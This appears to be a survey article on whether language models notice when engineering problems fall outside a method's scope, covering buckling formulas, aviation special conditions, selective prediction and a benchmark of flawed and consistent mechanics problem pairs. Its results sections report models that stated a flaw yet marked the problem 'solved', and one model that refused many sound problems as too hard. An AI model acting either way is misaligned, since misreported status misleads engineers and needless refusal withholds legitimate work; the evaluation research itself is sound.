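# Can language models notice when a case falls outside the scope of standard engineering reasoning?

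## What makes a case fall outside standard engineering reasoning?

Standard engineering reasoning means answering a technical question with a method that other engineers have already worked out and tested. The method may be a formula, a design code, a checklist of known hazards or a standard, which is a published document in which a committee or regulator sets out how to design, test or assess a class of product. Each method is valid, or meant for use, only under certain conditions, which make up its scope. Engineers now also ask language models, which are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Such a model may calculate correctly and still fail to notice that the method does not fit the case.

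In standard engineering reasoning, an engineer classifies the case (for example, as a column in compression), picks the accepted method for that class, and applies it. Each step relies on assumptions. Classifying the case assumes that it has no important features beyond those that define the class. Picking the method assumes that it works for every member of the class. Applying it assumes that the numbers are complete, correct and physically possible. Textbooks tend to state a method's conditions once, when deriving it, and omit them from the worked examples. Many of the other assumptions are just common knowledge in a trade. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, a set of engineering problems for testing language models, count the ability to recognise valid approximations and implicit assumptions as part of engineering skill.

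Skipping the check is usually harmless because most cases are ordinary. It can cause problems in an atypical case, which has a feature that makes the usual method inapplicable or misleading.

### A column too short for its formula

A column is a straight member that carries a load along its length. A long, thin one fails by buckling: it bows sideways all at once, at a load that would not have crushed the material. Leonhard Euler worked out that load in the middle of the eighteenth century. Written as a stress, his result is

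σ = π²E/λ²

where E is the stiffness of the material and λ is the slenderness, the column's effective length divided by a measure of how widely its cross-section spreads. Arora and Wang, in *Design of Compression Members*, list what the derivation assumes: the column is long, slender, straight, homogeneous and elastic (it springs back when the load comes off), and the load runs exactly through its centre. None of these conditions appears as a term in the formula.

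Take a common steel with E = 210 GPa and a yield stress of 250 MPa, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently. A column with λ = 100 gets a buckling stress of about 207 MPa, which looks reasonable. A stockier column with λ = 40 gets about 1,295 MPa. That is five times the yield stress, so the steel would give way long before the column reached it, and the formula does not apply. For the formula to hold at all, the stress it yields must stay below 250 MPa, which requires

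λ > π√(E/σ_yield) = π√(210,000/250) ≈ 91.

The arithmetic doesn't show when the buckling formula stops applying. The calculation is as easy for λ = 40 as for λ = 100, and since the yield stress is not in the formula, someone who only substitutes numbers has no reason to look it up. Varma's *Compression Member Design*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, gives an example using a real steel section with a yield stress of 50 ksi (thousand pounds per square inch). At 20 feet long, the formula gives a buckling stress of 30 ksi, safely below yield. At 10 feet, it gives almost 120 ksi, which Varma calls "ridiculous".

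The usual remedy is a second formula. Below a slenderness of 4.71√(E/σ_yield), about 137 for the steel above, the US steel code replaces Euler's stress with 0.658^(σ_yield/σ) × σ_yield, where σ is still the Euler stress. For the column with λ = 40, this gives about 231 MPa. At λ = 91, Euler's stress has just fallen to the yield stress of 250 MPa, but the code gives about 165 MPa. Real columns are slightly crooked and carry stresses left over from manufacture, so checking that Euler's stress doesn't exceed yield is necessary but not enough to make it safe to use.

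The replacement has limits too, since the version that Varma presents covers only channels and sections with two axes of symmetry. A T-shaped section can twist as it buckles, so it needs a different calculation. A column with thin enough walls can crumple locally before it buckles as a whole.

People who lose track of a method's scope can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good method, as happened with Euler's formula. *Column design* (Yura, 2018) recounts that early experimenters tested columns whose ends and materials did not meet Euler's assumptions, then doubted his theory when the results disagreed with it. Eaton Hodgkinson, who hoped to confirm the formula, published tests on more than 250 iron and timber columns in 1840 and found that strength fell with length to the power 1.7 instead of 2. By Yura's account, the formula lay dormant for more than 150 years, until experiments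 with carefully designed end fixtures showed that it was correct for the columns Euler had described.

### Five kinds of departure

The short column violates an assumption of the method, but such a violation need not make every result wrong. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, describe a shallow curved strip, clamped at both ends, that snaps through when pressed in the middle. A textbook shortcut predicts the critical force to within 0.3% but gets the bending moment at the clamps wrong by 68%. Whether the shortcut is in scope depends on which of the two quantities the engineer wants.

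A case also falls outside standard engineering reasoning when the problem states a physically impossible condition. Yang and Wang make such problems by changing one value or premise in a solvable one, so that a beam carries more than its collapse load or a turbine disk spins faster than its burst speed. In another of their problems, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but cannot pull down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem statement gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward at that end. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which also uses beams and disks, includes cases that exceed the limit by as little as 0.01%.

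Data may also be missing. Suppose a question gives a column's length, section and steel, but not how its ends are held. Euler's formula needs an effective length, which is half the real length if both ends are rigidly fixed and twice the real length if one end is fixed and the other free. The buckling load varies with the inverse square of the effective length, so the possible answers differ by up to a factor of 16. A solver who silently assumes hinged ends, the textbook default, will still produce a definite number.

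A case often falls outside a standard because the product is unlike anything the standard's writers had in mind. When Boeing designed the 787 airliner with lithium-ion batteries, the US battery rules for large airliners dated from 1965, with additions in 1977 and 1978 on fires in nickel-cadmium batteries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reviewed the rules and found that they did not cover several ways the new batteries could fail. Some lithium-ion cells, for example, contain a flammable liquid. The FAA had never applied its fire-protection rule for flammable fluids to airliner batteries, because the liquids in the older types do not burn. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) for the aircraft therefore set nine requirements for these batteries in place of part of the existing rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the FAA prescribes special conditions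 when a "novel or unusual design feature" leaves its rules without adequate or appropriate safety standards. The US Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions* for Boeing 757s apply the same procedure to lithium batteries in underwater locator beacons.

Although the regulator had noticed the mismatch, batteries failed on two 787s in January 2013, one parked in Boston and one in flight over Japan. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, found that Boeing's safety assessment had assumed, without discussion or justification, that a short circuit inside one cell would make only that cell vent, without fire. In Boston the overheating spread to the other seven cells. Boeing had estimated one venting in about 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had two in under 52,000, several hundred times the predicted rate. One of the nine requirements forbade uncontrolled rises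 in temperature, but the FAA's engineers had not recognised that a short circuit could cause overheating that spread from cell to cell, and they did not require a test for it.

Finally, a hazard may be missing from every checklist. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, swayed sideways under the crowds on its opening day in June 2000. Its designers had allowed for some sideways force from walkers, but far less than the crowd produced. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* attributes the movement to a "little-known phenomenon" that would affect many other bridges under similar crowds. There were a few earlier reports of it, but the design codes had not incorporated them. Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, says in *The Millennium Bridge* that the investigation was the first to bring a solution into codes and standards. Explaining the mechanism took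 longer than repairing the bridge. Early explanations held that pedestrians fell into step with the bridge. *Emergence of London Millennium Bridge Instability* (2021) instead examines how the steps people take to keep their balance can add energy to a sway that has already begun.

Noticing these departures takes different kinds of knowledge. Someone who knows mechanics can find a violated assumption, an impossible state or a missing value from the problem statement alone. Seeing that a product does not suit a standard requires knowing something about what the standard was meant to regulate. Identifying an unlisted hazard takes imagination, or knowledge of an obscure report that nobody has yet turned into a rule.

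### Impossible is not the same as out of scope

Impossible problems and out-of-scope problems look much alike, because in both the usual procedure runs to the end and produces a number that nobody should use. An out-of-scope problem still has a right answer, but it takes a different method to find it. For example, a steel column with λ = 40 has a definite strength, and a better method gives 231 MPa. No method can give the forces inside a beam that is holding up more than its collapse load, because such a beam cannot exist, so the right reply is to reject the statement or ask which value is mistaken. A small change of wording can make an out-of-scope problem impossible, as when the solver is told that the λ = 40 column is standing undamaged under 1,295 MPa and is asked how much it has shortened.

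The distinction between impossible problems and out-of-scope cases affects what a test can show. Impossible problems are convenient for researchers because a solver program can certify the flaw and only one verdict is correct. But a model that works through such a problem properly will run into a contradiction. An out-of-scope case contains no contradiction. Its data are all true, and the mismatch is between the case and a method that the question may never mention. Rejecting every overloaded beam therefore doesn't show that a model would set aside Euler's formula for a short column, although it would be rash to trust a model with short columns if it accepts overloaded beams.

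### Four things a model can do

Suppose a language model's prompt, the text it is given, contains the data for the λ = 40 column and asks for the column's buckling stress by Euler's formula. The model may notice that the result lies beyond yield, and it may say so in its reply. It may decline to give a figure, which researchers call abstention and measure in several ways, or it may choose a better method and give 231 MPa. A model can do any one of these without the others, except that it can hardly report a problem it has not noticed.

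Noticing is the hardest to observe because researchers usually have only text to examine. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before a final answer, which gives researchers more to inspect and gives the models room to compare 1,295 with 250. But the models may not make that comparison, and the written steps are an incomplete record of what they compute. In practice, researchers can look instead for recognition, which is a statement anywhere in the reply that something in the case does not fit.

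A model that recognizes such a case may still answer it. When Yang and Wang posed the beam problem with the false gauge reading, one model pointed out that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, set it aside, returned numbers for a beam that lifts, and marked the problem "solved". An engineer could learn of the inconsistency from the model's note, but a program that reads only the word "solved" would miss it. Declining also doesn't prove that a model has noticed a flaw. Another model in the same test declined many sound problems as well as flawed ones, and the only reason it gave was that the computation was too hard to do by hand.

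The best response depends on how the case departs from the standard one. If the end conditions of a column are missing, the model should ask for them or give the answer for each possibility. If the beam has already collapsed, the model should decline. For the short column, refusing is safe but not very useful, because the right formula is in the code. With the 787, the FAA noticed the gap, published it, set aside the part of the old rule that did not fit, and wrote a better replacement, though it was still not good enough.

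If a model uses a better method from the start, it can be hard to tell whether it noticed the limits of Euler's formula. Asked for the column's strength, a model might apply the code's formula and answer 231 MPa without mentioning Euler's. That is correct, and a busy engineer would do the same. But the answer doesn't show whether the model checked the slenderness or has just seen many exercises that use the code's formula. Testing it on a column with very thin walls or a T-shaped section would show which, because the code's formula can also fail there.

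## How can a test show that a model has noticed?

A test made up only of solvable problems cannot show whether a model checks that its method applies. If every column in the test is slender, a model that uses Euler's formula on anything called a column gets full marks, and so does a model that first checks the slenderness against the limit. Their scores differ only if the test includes a short column. Real models differ in this way too. In Yang and Wang's mechanics test, GPT-5.5 solved fewer of the solvable problems than Claude Opus 4.8 but rejected four times as many of the impossible ones.

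If a test adds impossible problems and counts only how many of them a model refuses, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. In Yang and Wang's test, gpt-oss-120b, the model that called so many problems too hard to do by hand, rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems. It also rejected 14 of 30 sound ones, so the 10 rejections don't show that it can spot flaws.

### Posing each problem twice

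Yang and Wang therefore pose each impossible problem, the flawed twin, alongside the solvable problem it was made from, the consistent twin. A reply counts as a rejection if it marks the problem as unsolvable or withholds a required answer. The replies give three rates:

- Rejection rate = flawed twins rejected ÷ all flawed twins
- False-alarm rate = consistent twins rejected ÷ all consistent twins
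- Joint success = pairs with the consistent twin solved and the flawed twin rejected ÷ all pairs

A model that answers everything and a model that refuses everything both have a joint success of zero. A model that made no calculation errors but refused half of all problems at random would still succeed on about a quarter of the pairs by luck. Joint success can also fall while rejections rise. When Yang and Wang changed the answer format for Claude Sonnet 5.5, it rejected all 30 flawed twins, up from 27, but it solved four fewer consistent twins, and its joint successes fell from 26 to 25.

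Joint success depends on both noticing flaws and solving problems, so a model that cannot solve the consistent twin scores zero however well it spots flaws. Reporting all three rates is more informative. However, none of them requires the model to give a reason, so it could reject the right problem on the wrong grounds. To measure recognition separately, Yang and Wang had AI raters record whether each reply stated the flaw, with the models' names hidden. No human expert checked the raters' labels. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, also measure detection separately from abstention, using an AI judge that they checked against human annotators.

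A model might also pick out flawed problems by their appearance, without calculating anything. If the impossible beams all carry unusually large loads, for example, it can just reject large loads. One check is to draw a flawed and a sound problem at random and see how often the stated load or speed alone tells them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Yang and Wang's 30 pairs, the figure was between 0.94 and 1. A model that sees one problem at a time doesn't know the range of the others, so the difference in values may have helped it very little, but the test can't rule out that it helped. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* draws the sound and flawed problems from the same range of values, which lowers the figure to between 0.48 and 0.57.

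### When it pays to decline

A model may decline to answer because it is unsure, without having found anything wrong with the case. C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, analysed this "reject option" in 1957 and derived the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. In Chow's scheme, the machine leaves a character unclassified if the probability of its best guess is below a threshold. Researchers now call this approach selective prediction.

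*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system as two functions. The first, f(x), gives an answer to case x. The second, g(x), equals 1 if the system answers and 0 if it declines. Two quantities then describe its performance:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here E is the average over all cases, y is the true answer, and ℓ is the loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

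Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 20%. If it declines the 30 questions on which it is least confident, and 15 of those would have been wrong, it gives 70 answers with 5 errors. Coverage drops to 70% and risk to about 7%, but the model also withholds 15 right answers. Raising the confidence threshold step by step and plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. If the model's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the curve would be flat, because declining 30 questions at random leaves the risk at 20%.

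*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. A user can set the highest acceptable risk and have the model answer as many cases as possible within that limit, or set the coverage and minimize the risk. A design office would presumably want to set the risk, but if it has only one person to review the declined cases, it may have to set the coverage instead.

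A payoff can also determine the threshold. Say that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and declining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability q of being correct, the expected score for answering is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−9) = 10q − 9.

This is greater than 0 only if q > 0.9, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds 90%. Answering loses one point on average at q = 0.8 and gains half a point at q = 0.95. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) shows that for any penalty λ, the condition is q > λ/(1 + λ). A threshold of t therefore requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a 50% threshold and 99 for 99%.

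If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and any guess scores at least as well as declining. Most tests of language models work like this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that developers who tune models to such tests teach the models to guess.

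A model may not obey a confidence threshold stated in its prompt. According to He and colleagues, an earlier attempt to train one model to follow any threshold failed because the training compared several responses to each question and rescaled their rewards to a common spread. When the responses earned only two different rewards, a penalty of 9 had the same effect as a penalty of 1. He and colleagues removed the rescaling and softened the largest penalties. Their small model then declined about 19% of questions when the prompt asked for 10% confidence and about 49% when it asked for 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of 90%.

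The threshold helps a model catch a violation of scope only if the model's confidence covers the choice of method as well as the arithmetic. Asked for the λ = 40 column's buckling stress by Euler's formula, a model can be almost certain of 1,295 MPa because its arithmetic is right, and still miss that the column is outside the formula's scope.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and give every possible next token a probability. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can read the probability of the option that the model picks. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on factual questions. When they compared a random right answer with a random wrong one, the right answer had the higher probability about 90% of the time.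 The raw probabilities needed a large correction before they matched the model's accuracy, and the researchers fitted that correction on a separate set of questions of the same kind.

Kumaran and colleagues also showed that confidence affects whether a model declines to answer. They recorded the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B on high- and low-confidence answers, took the difference between the two, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity on new questions. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

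Token probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, and they can be a poor guide to accuracy. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports an average gap of 38 percentage points between token-based confidence and accuracy for one small reasoning model on school science questions. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and using the probability of "True" as its confidence, narrowed the gap only to 32–34 points.

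A simpler test is to ask the model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. It scored these percentages by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and guessing at random with 25% confidence every time scores 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, but five of the 15 did worse than random guessing. Some of the questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models mostly gave 25% on these, so they could at least detect that they were guessing.

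Training can make stated confidence less reliable. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites 2025 research in which the stated confidence of models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) was usually less reliable than their token probabilities.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared this agreement with stated confidence for three open models. On the 969 engineering questions in the test, a single stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time. The figure was 75% for agreement between two attempts and 84% for agreement among eight. Combining agreement and stated confidence from two attempts raised it to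 87%, so the two signals evidently carry different information.

Agreement between a model's attempts is least useful when they all make the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 attempts per question by the older GPT-4.1 models on graduate-level science. GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 52% of the time. Keeping only the questions on which at least 80% of its attempts agreed gave a coverage of 77% and a selective risk of 48%, only slightly better. The same rule helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was told to reason step by step, reducing its risk from 42% to 28% at a coverage of 59%. A short column could easily lead every attempt to the same wrong answer, because if they all apply Euler's formula, all 50 will agree on 1,295 MPa.

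Confidence estimates also tend to be less accurate on unfamiliar material. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one estimator that combined agreement with stated confidence was off by about 18 points on questions like those in its training and by about 31 points on other kinds. The paper's training method reduced both errors, but the second remained larger. A confidence threshold that works on routine engineering questions may therefore fail on unusual ones.

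### Requests that fit nothing on the list

Designers of automated assistants worked on out-of-scope requests before large language models were widely used. These assistants have a fixed list of intents, or things a user may want, such as checking a bank balance. A program called an intent classifier assigns each message to one of them. Most earlier test sets contained only messages that matched some intent, so a classifier could score well without being able to detect out-of-scope requests.

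Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, introduced the dataset now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 messages covering 150 intents, and 1,200 more that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". They tried three ways to detect the out-of-scope messages: training the classifier on out-of-scope examples as a 151st intent, treating a message as out of scope when the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold, and using a separate program to check first whether a message was in scope. The best classifier, built on the language model BERT, sorted about 96% of in-scope messages correctly, but no method caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones.

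The messages were hard to catch because they resembled ordinary ones. In earlier work on "out-of-distribution" detection, researchers took foreign examples from other datasets or from classes left out of training, so those examples differed more obviously.

Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026), and they now use language models as well as classifiers to detect out-of-scope messages. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) puts every intent in the prompt, along with a definition of "out of scope". In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), a classifier passes only the messages it classifies with low confidence to a language model, which picks one of the most likely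 intents or answers "none". The researchers train the model to answer "none" by giving it ordinary messages with lists that leave out the correct intent.

In CLINC150, a query is out of scope when it fits none of the listed intents. A short column, however, fits "column in compression", and its description may match that of a slender column word for word except for one length. A detector that looks for unfamiliar cases would miss the short column, and it might flag an ordinary column described in unusual words. The assistant's designer also lists every intent, whereas an engineering question seldom includes the conditions under which the formula it calls for applies. A high score on CLINC150 is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice one disqualifying feature in a familiar-looking case.

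### Rare cases and false alarms

Atypical cases are rare in ordinary work, so even a small false-alarm rate can make most of a model's flags wrong. Suppose a firm gives a model 1,000 cases, of which 10 are atypical. The model flags 9 of the 10 atypical cases (90%) and about 49 of the other 990 (5%). Only 9 of its roughly 58 flags are right, or about 15%. If half of the 1,000 cases were atypical, as in a test made of pairs, the same model would raise 475 flags and 450 of them would be right, or about 95%.

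*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) calls this share precision and reports it alongside the rejection rate. Its large collection of questions includes some that models should answer and some they should decline. Precision measured on a test applies to a workplace only if atypical cases are about as common there. The rejection and false-alarm rates don't depend directly on how common atypical cases are, so a firm can combine them with its own estimate of that frequency to work out the precision it should expect.

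The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the flags in the example to be right, and the existing mechanics tests are too small to establish a rate that low. Three of the models in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* raised no false alarm on 70 sound problems, but a model with a true false-alarm rate of 4% would have about a 6% chance of doing the same.

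Checking 58 flagged cases to find 9 atypical ones may be well worth an engineer's time if a missed case could lead to a collapse. But people who find most of the warnings groundless may stop reading them. The tenth atypical case is also among the 940 or so that the model did not flag.

### What a warning changes

Researchers can raise the number of rejections by telling the model that some problems may be flawed. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions, and it answered 637 correctly. They then posed the same questions with an extra option for declining, and warned the model that some might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe. Every question had a correct answer. GPT-4o declined 566 of them, answered 300 correctly and got 134 wrong. If it had declined the same number at random, it would have had about 276 right answers and 158 wrong ones, so it chose which questions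 to decline only slightly better than chance. If some of the questions had been flawed, many of these refusals would have counted as successes.

A warning also changes what the test measures, from whether a model looks for flaws by itself to whether it can find them when told to look. The unwarned version is closer to ordinary use, because an engineer who knows enough to warn the model about slenderness hardly needs the model to notice it. But Yang and Wang's unwarned prompt offers "cannot solve" as a possible status, which reminds the model that it may decline, and a colleague's email asking for a buckling load would not include that reminder.

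Yang and Wang's full warning tells the model to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data. It also changes the answer form, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking what kind of defect the problem has. Every model that had missed flawed problems rejected more of them under this warning, but five models also raised more false alarms. Yang and Wang also tried prompts that changed only the instructions or only the answer form.

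A payoff also works partly as a warning, since it reminds the model that it may decline. With a 9-point penalty for a wrong answer, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 valid beam problems in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*.

The exact wording also matters. Kumaran and colleagues told several models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated percentage. Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model paraphrase the instruction in 20 ways, and with 13 of those Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the most effective paraphrase in their main experiment, which makes sense for studying how confidence works but would overstate a model's performance in a test of whether it declines unprompted. If a reworded prompt raises rejections,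 testers also have to run the consistent twins with that prompt to tell whether the model has become better at finding flaws or just more willing to refuse.

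## Do models reject mechanics problems that are impossible as stated?

Yang and Wang tested 14 language models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems at the end of September 2026. Three models rejected the impossible version in all 30 pairs. A fourth model solved three quarters of a separate set of valid problems but rejected only seven of the impossible ones. Three other strong models identified the flaw in every problem they failed to reject, and wrote it down before reporting the problem as solved.

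### Five families of problems

The 30 pairs come from five families, six pairs to each. Every family combines two kinds of behaviour that textbook shortcuts treat separately, such as a beam springing back and a beam bending for good. Each family has its own flaw:

- A steel beam crosses two spans, and its middle support has sunk. The loads grow together by a common load factor. The flawed twin states a load factor above the one at which the beam collapses, then asks what bending moment remains after unloading.
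- A beam lies on a bed that pushes up but never pulls down. The flawed twin reports a gauge reading that the loads rule out.
- A shallow curved strip, clamped at both ends, serves as a switch that snaps through under a force. In the flawed twin, its rise is no more than its own thickness. A strip that flat never snaps.
- A turbine disk spins faster than its working speed in a test. The flawed twin sets the test speed above the speed at which the disk bursts.
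- A disk grips a shaft because its hole is slightly too small for it. A spin test stretches the hole permanently. The flawed twin says that the fit stays tight, although the hole has grown by more than the original overlap.

Two programs solve each problem by different methods, and Yang and Wang kept a problem only if the two agreed to within one part in a million on every graded answer. For the first three families they also ran OpenSees, a public structural simulation program, and it reproduced every flaw: the overloaded beam collapses early, the end with the gauge lifts, and the force on the flat strip rises steadily without a snap. The disk and shrink-fit problems were checked only by the original two programs. Agreement between programs rules out most calculation errors, but not an assumption that both share. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical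 limits* identifies one such assumption in the two-span beam problem, where the weaker of the two sections is taken to govern at the middle support, although the problem text does not state this.

The prompt told each model to act as an expert mechanical engineer and work without tools, code or internet access. Each reply had to end with a structured answer containing the status "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt did not mention flaws in the problems.

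### The beam and the gauge

One of the beams on a bed is 7.8 m long. It carries 130 kN at 3.7 m from its left end and 510 kN at 6.2 m. Wherever the beam sinks by an amount w, the bed pushes back in proportion, and wherever the beam rises, the bed does nothing:

EI w'''' + k w H(w) = Σ Pᵢ δ(x − xᵢ)

Here EI is the beam's bending stiffness, k is the stiffness of the bed (about 30 MN per square metre), and the right-hand side represents each load Pᵢ at its position xᵢ. H(w) equals 1 where the beam sinks and 0 where it lifts, which makes the problem hard because we don't know in advance which part of the beam touches the bed.

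A rough check takes a minute. The two loads together act at

(130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2) / 640 ≈ 5.69 m

from the left end, which is 1.79 m to the right of the middle. A perfectly rigid beam on such a bed lifts at one end as soon as the combined load lies more than a sixth of the length from the middle, which here is 1.30 m. So the left end of a rigid beam would already lift, by about 1.6 mm. The full calculation lets the beam bend and gives 3.49 mm, with the left 2.15 m clear of the bed.

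The equation has only one solution, so the loads, the beam and the bed determine the position of the left end, and the gauge reading isn't needed. In the consistent twin the reading is 3.49 mm upward, which agrees with the mechanics and gives away one of the five answers. In the flawed twin it is 2.84 mm downward, which contradicts the mechanics. The questions are the same in both twins and include which ends lift, how much of the beam stays in contact and how large the bending moment becomes.

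OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra calculated an uplift of about 3.49 mm, pointed out the contradiction, chose "cannot solve" and returned no numbers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the model mentioned earlier, noted the contradiction but disregarded the gauge reading and chose "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 also chose "solved", arguing that the downward reading confirmed the end was still in contact because a lifted end would show zero or upward movement. It then gave numbers for a beam touching the bed along its whole length. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, took 2.84 mm as the end's displacement and based its answer on that.

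The last three replies have the same status, but their reasoning differs greatly. Fable 5.1 got the mechanics right. Sonnet 5 looked at the right quantity, the movement of the left end, but wrongly concluded that the end stays in contact. Haiku 4.5 shows no sign of having checked anything. Yang and Wang sort all the missed flaws into these three kinds, according to whether the reply states the flaw, makes a check that could reveal it but draws the wrong conclusion, or does neither.

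### Solving and rejecting

The table shows results from each model's first run. The 25 valid problems come from the same five families but are separate from the pairs. "Flaw stated" counts replies that named the actual flaw, whether or not they rejected the problem.

| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Flawed twins rejected (of 30) | Flaw stated (of 30) | False alarms (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
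| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 23 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 26 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 24 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
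| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Models that solve more valid problems tend to reject more flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70, but the relationship is weak among models in the middle of the table. Five models solved between 13 and 19 valid problems, yet they rejected anywhere from 3 to 28 of the flawed versions. Opus 4.8 solved slightly more valid problems than GPT-5.5 (19 versus 16) but rejected far fewer flawed ones (7 versus 28). The difference in solving may be even smaller, because three of GPT-5.5's nine failures were calls that stalled.

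Opus 4.8 could do the mechanics, since it solved 25 of the 30 consistent twins, but it rejected the flawed version of only five of those. GPT-5.5 rejected the flawed version of all 12 problems whose consistent twin it failed to solve. This is possible because a model can detect a flaw without being able to solve the whole problem. To see that a load is past collapse, for example, it needs the collapse load but not the residual moment in the beam.

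Of the 279 rejections from models other than gpt-oss-120b, 275 named the flaw in the problem, so a rejection in this test is nearly always a sign that the model detected the flaw. The exception is gpt-oss-120b, whose rejections cited only the difficulty of the arithmetic.

The models missed flaws in more varied ways. Haiku 4.5 neither checked for the flaw nor mentioned it in 21 of its 30 replies. Sonnet 5 ran the check that reveals the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion in 14. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, but in 5 of those it still gave numbers for the impossible state. In one case, it gave 146.8 kN·m as the moment remaining in a beam after a load that it stated the beam could not carry.

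The 25 valid problems are also relevant to scope, because Yang and Wang kept a problem only if every standard textbook shortcut got at least one of its answers wrong by more than 10%. A model that solved one had therefore not simply applied a shortcut where it doesn't work. Seven of Sonnet 5's 12 wrong answers match a known shortcut, and four of those seven treat the snapping strip as if it could move in only one shape. The seven strongest models each solved at least 22 of the 25, so they can evidently solve such problems without the shortcuts. Comparing them with Sonnet 5 is unfair to Sonnet 5, though, because Yang and Wang chose most of the problem families after seeing it fail on trial problems from them.

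There are also only thirty pairs, six variations on each of five flaws. They are enough to distinguish a model with 3 rejections from one with 28, but not to rank the models near the top. They also provide little evidence about other kinds of flaw.

The ban on tools is another limit, since many engineers would let a model run a solver. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave a model tools to build a design problem from a written brief and check it. With the tools, correct specifications and refusals rose from 37 to 44 out of 50, but the model also delivered more wrong specifications as finished work.

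### Twelve misses that stated the flaw

Fable 5.1 failed to reject three flawed twins, Sonnet 5.5 two and Opus 5 seven. The models stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 of them they answered a repaired, physically possible version of the problem and still marked the original "solved".

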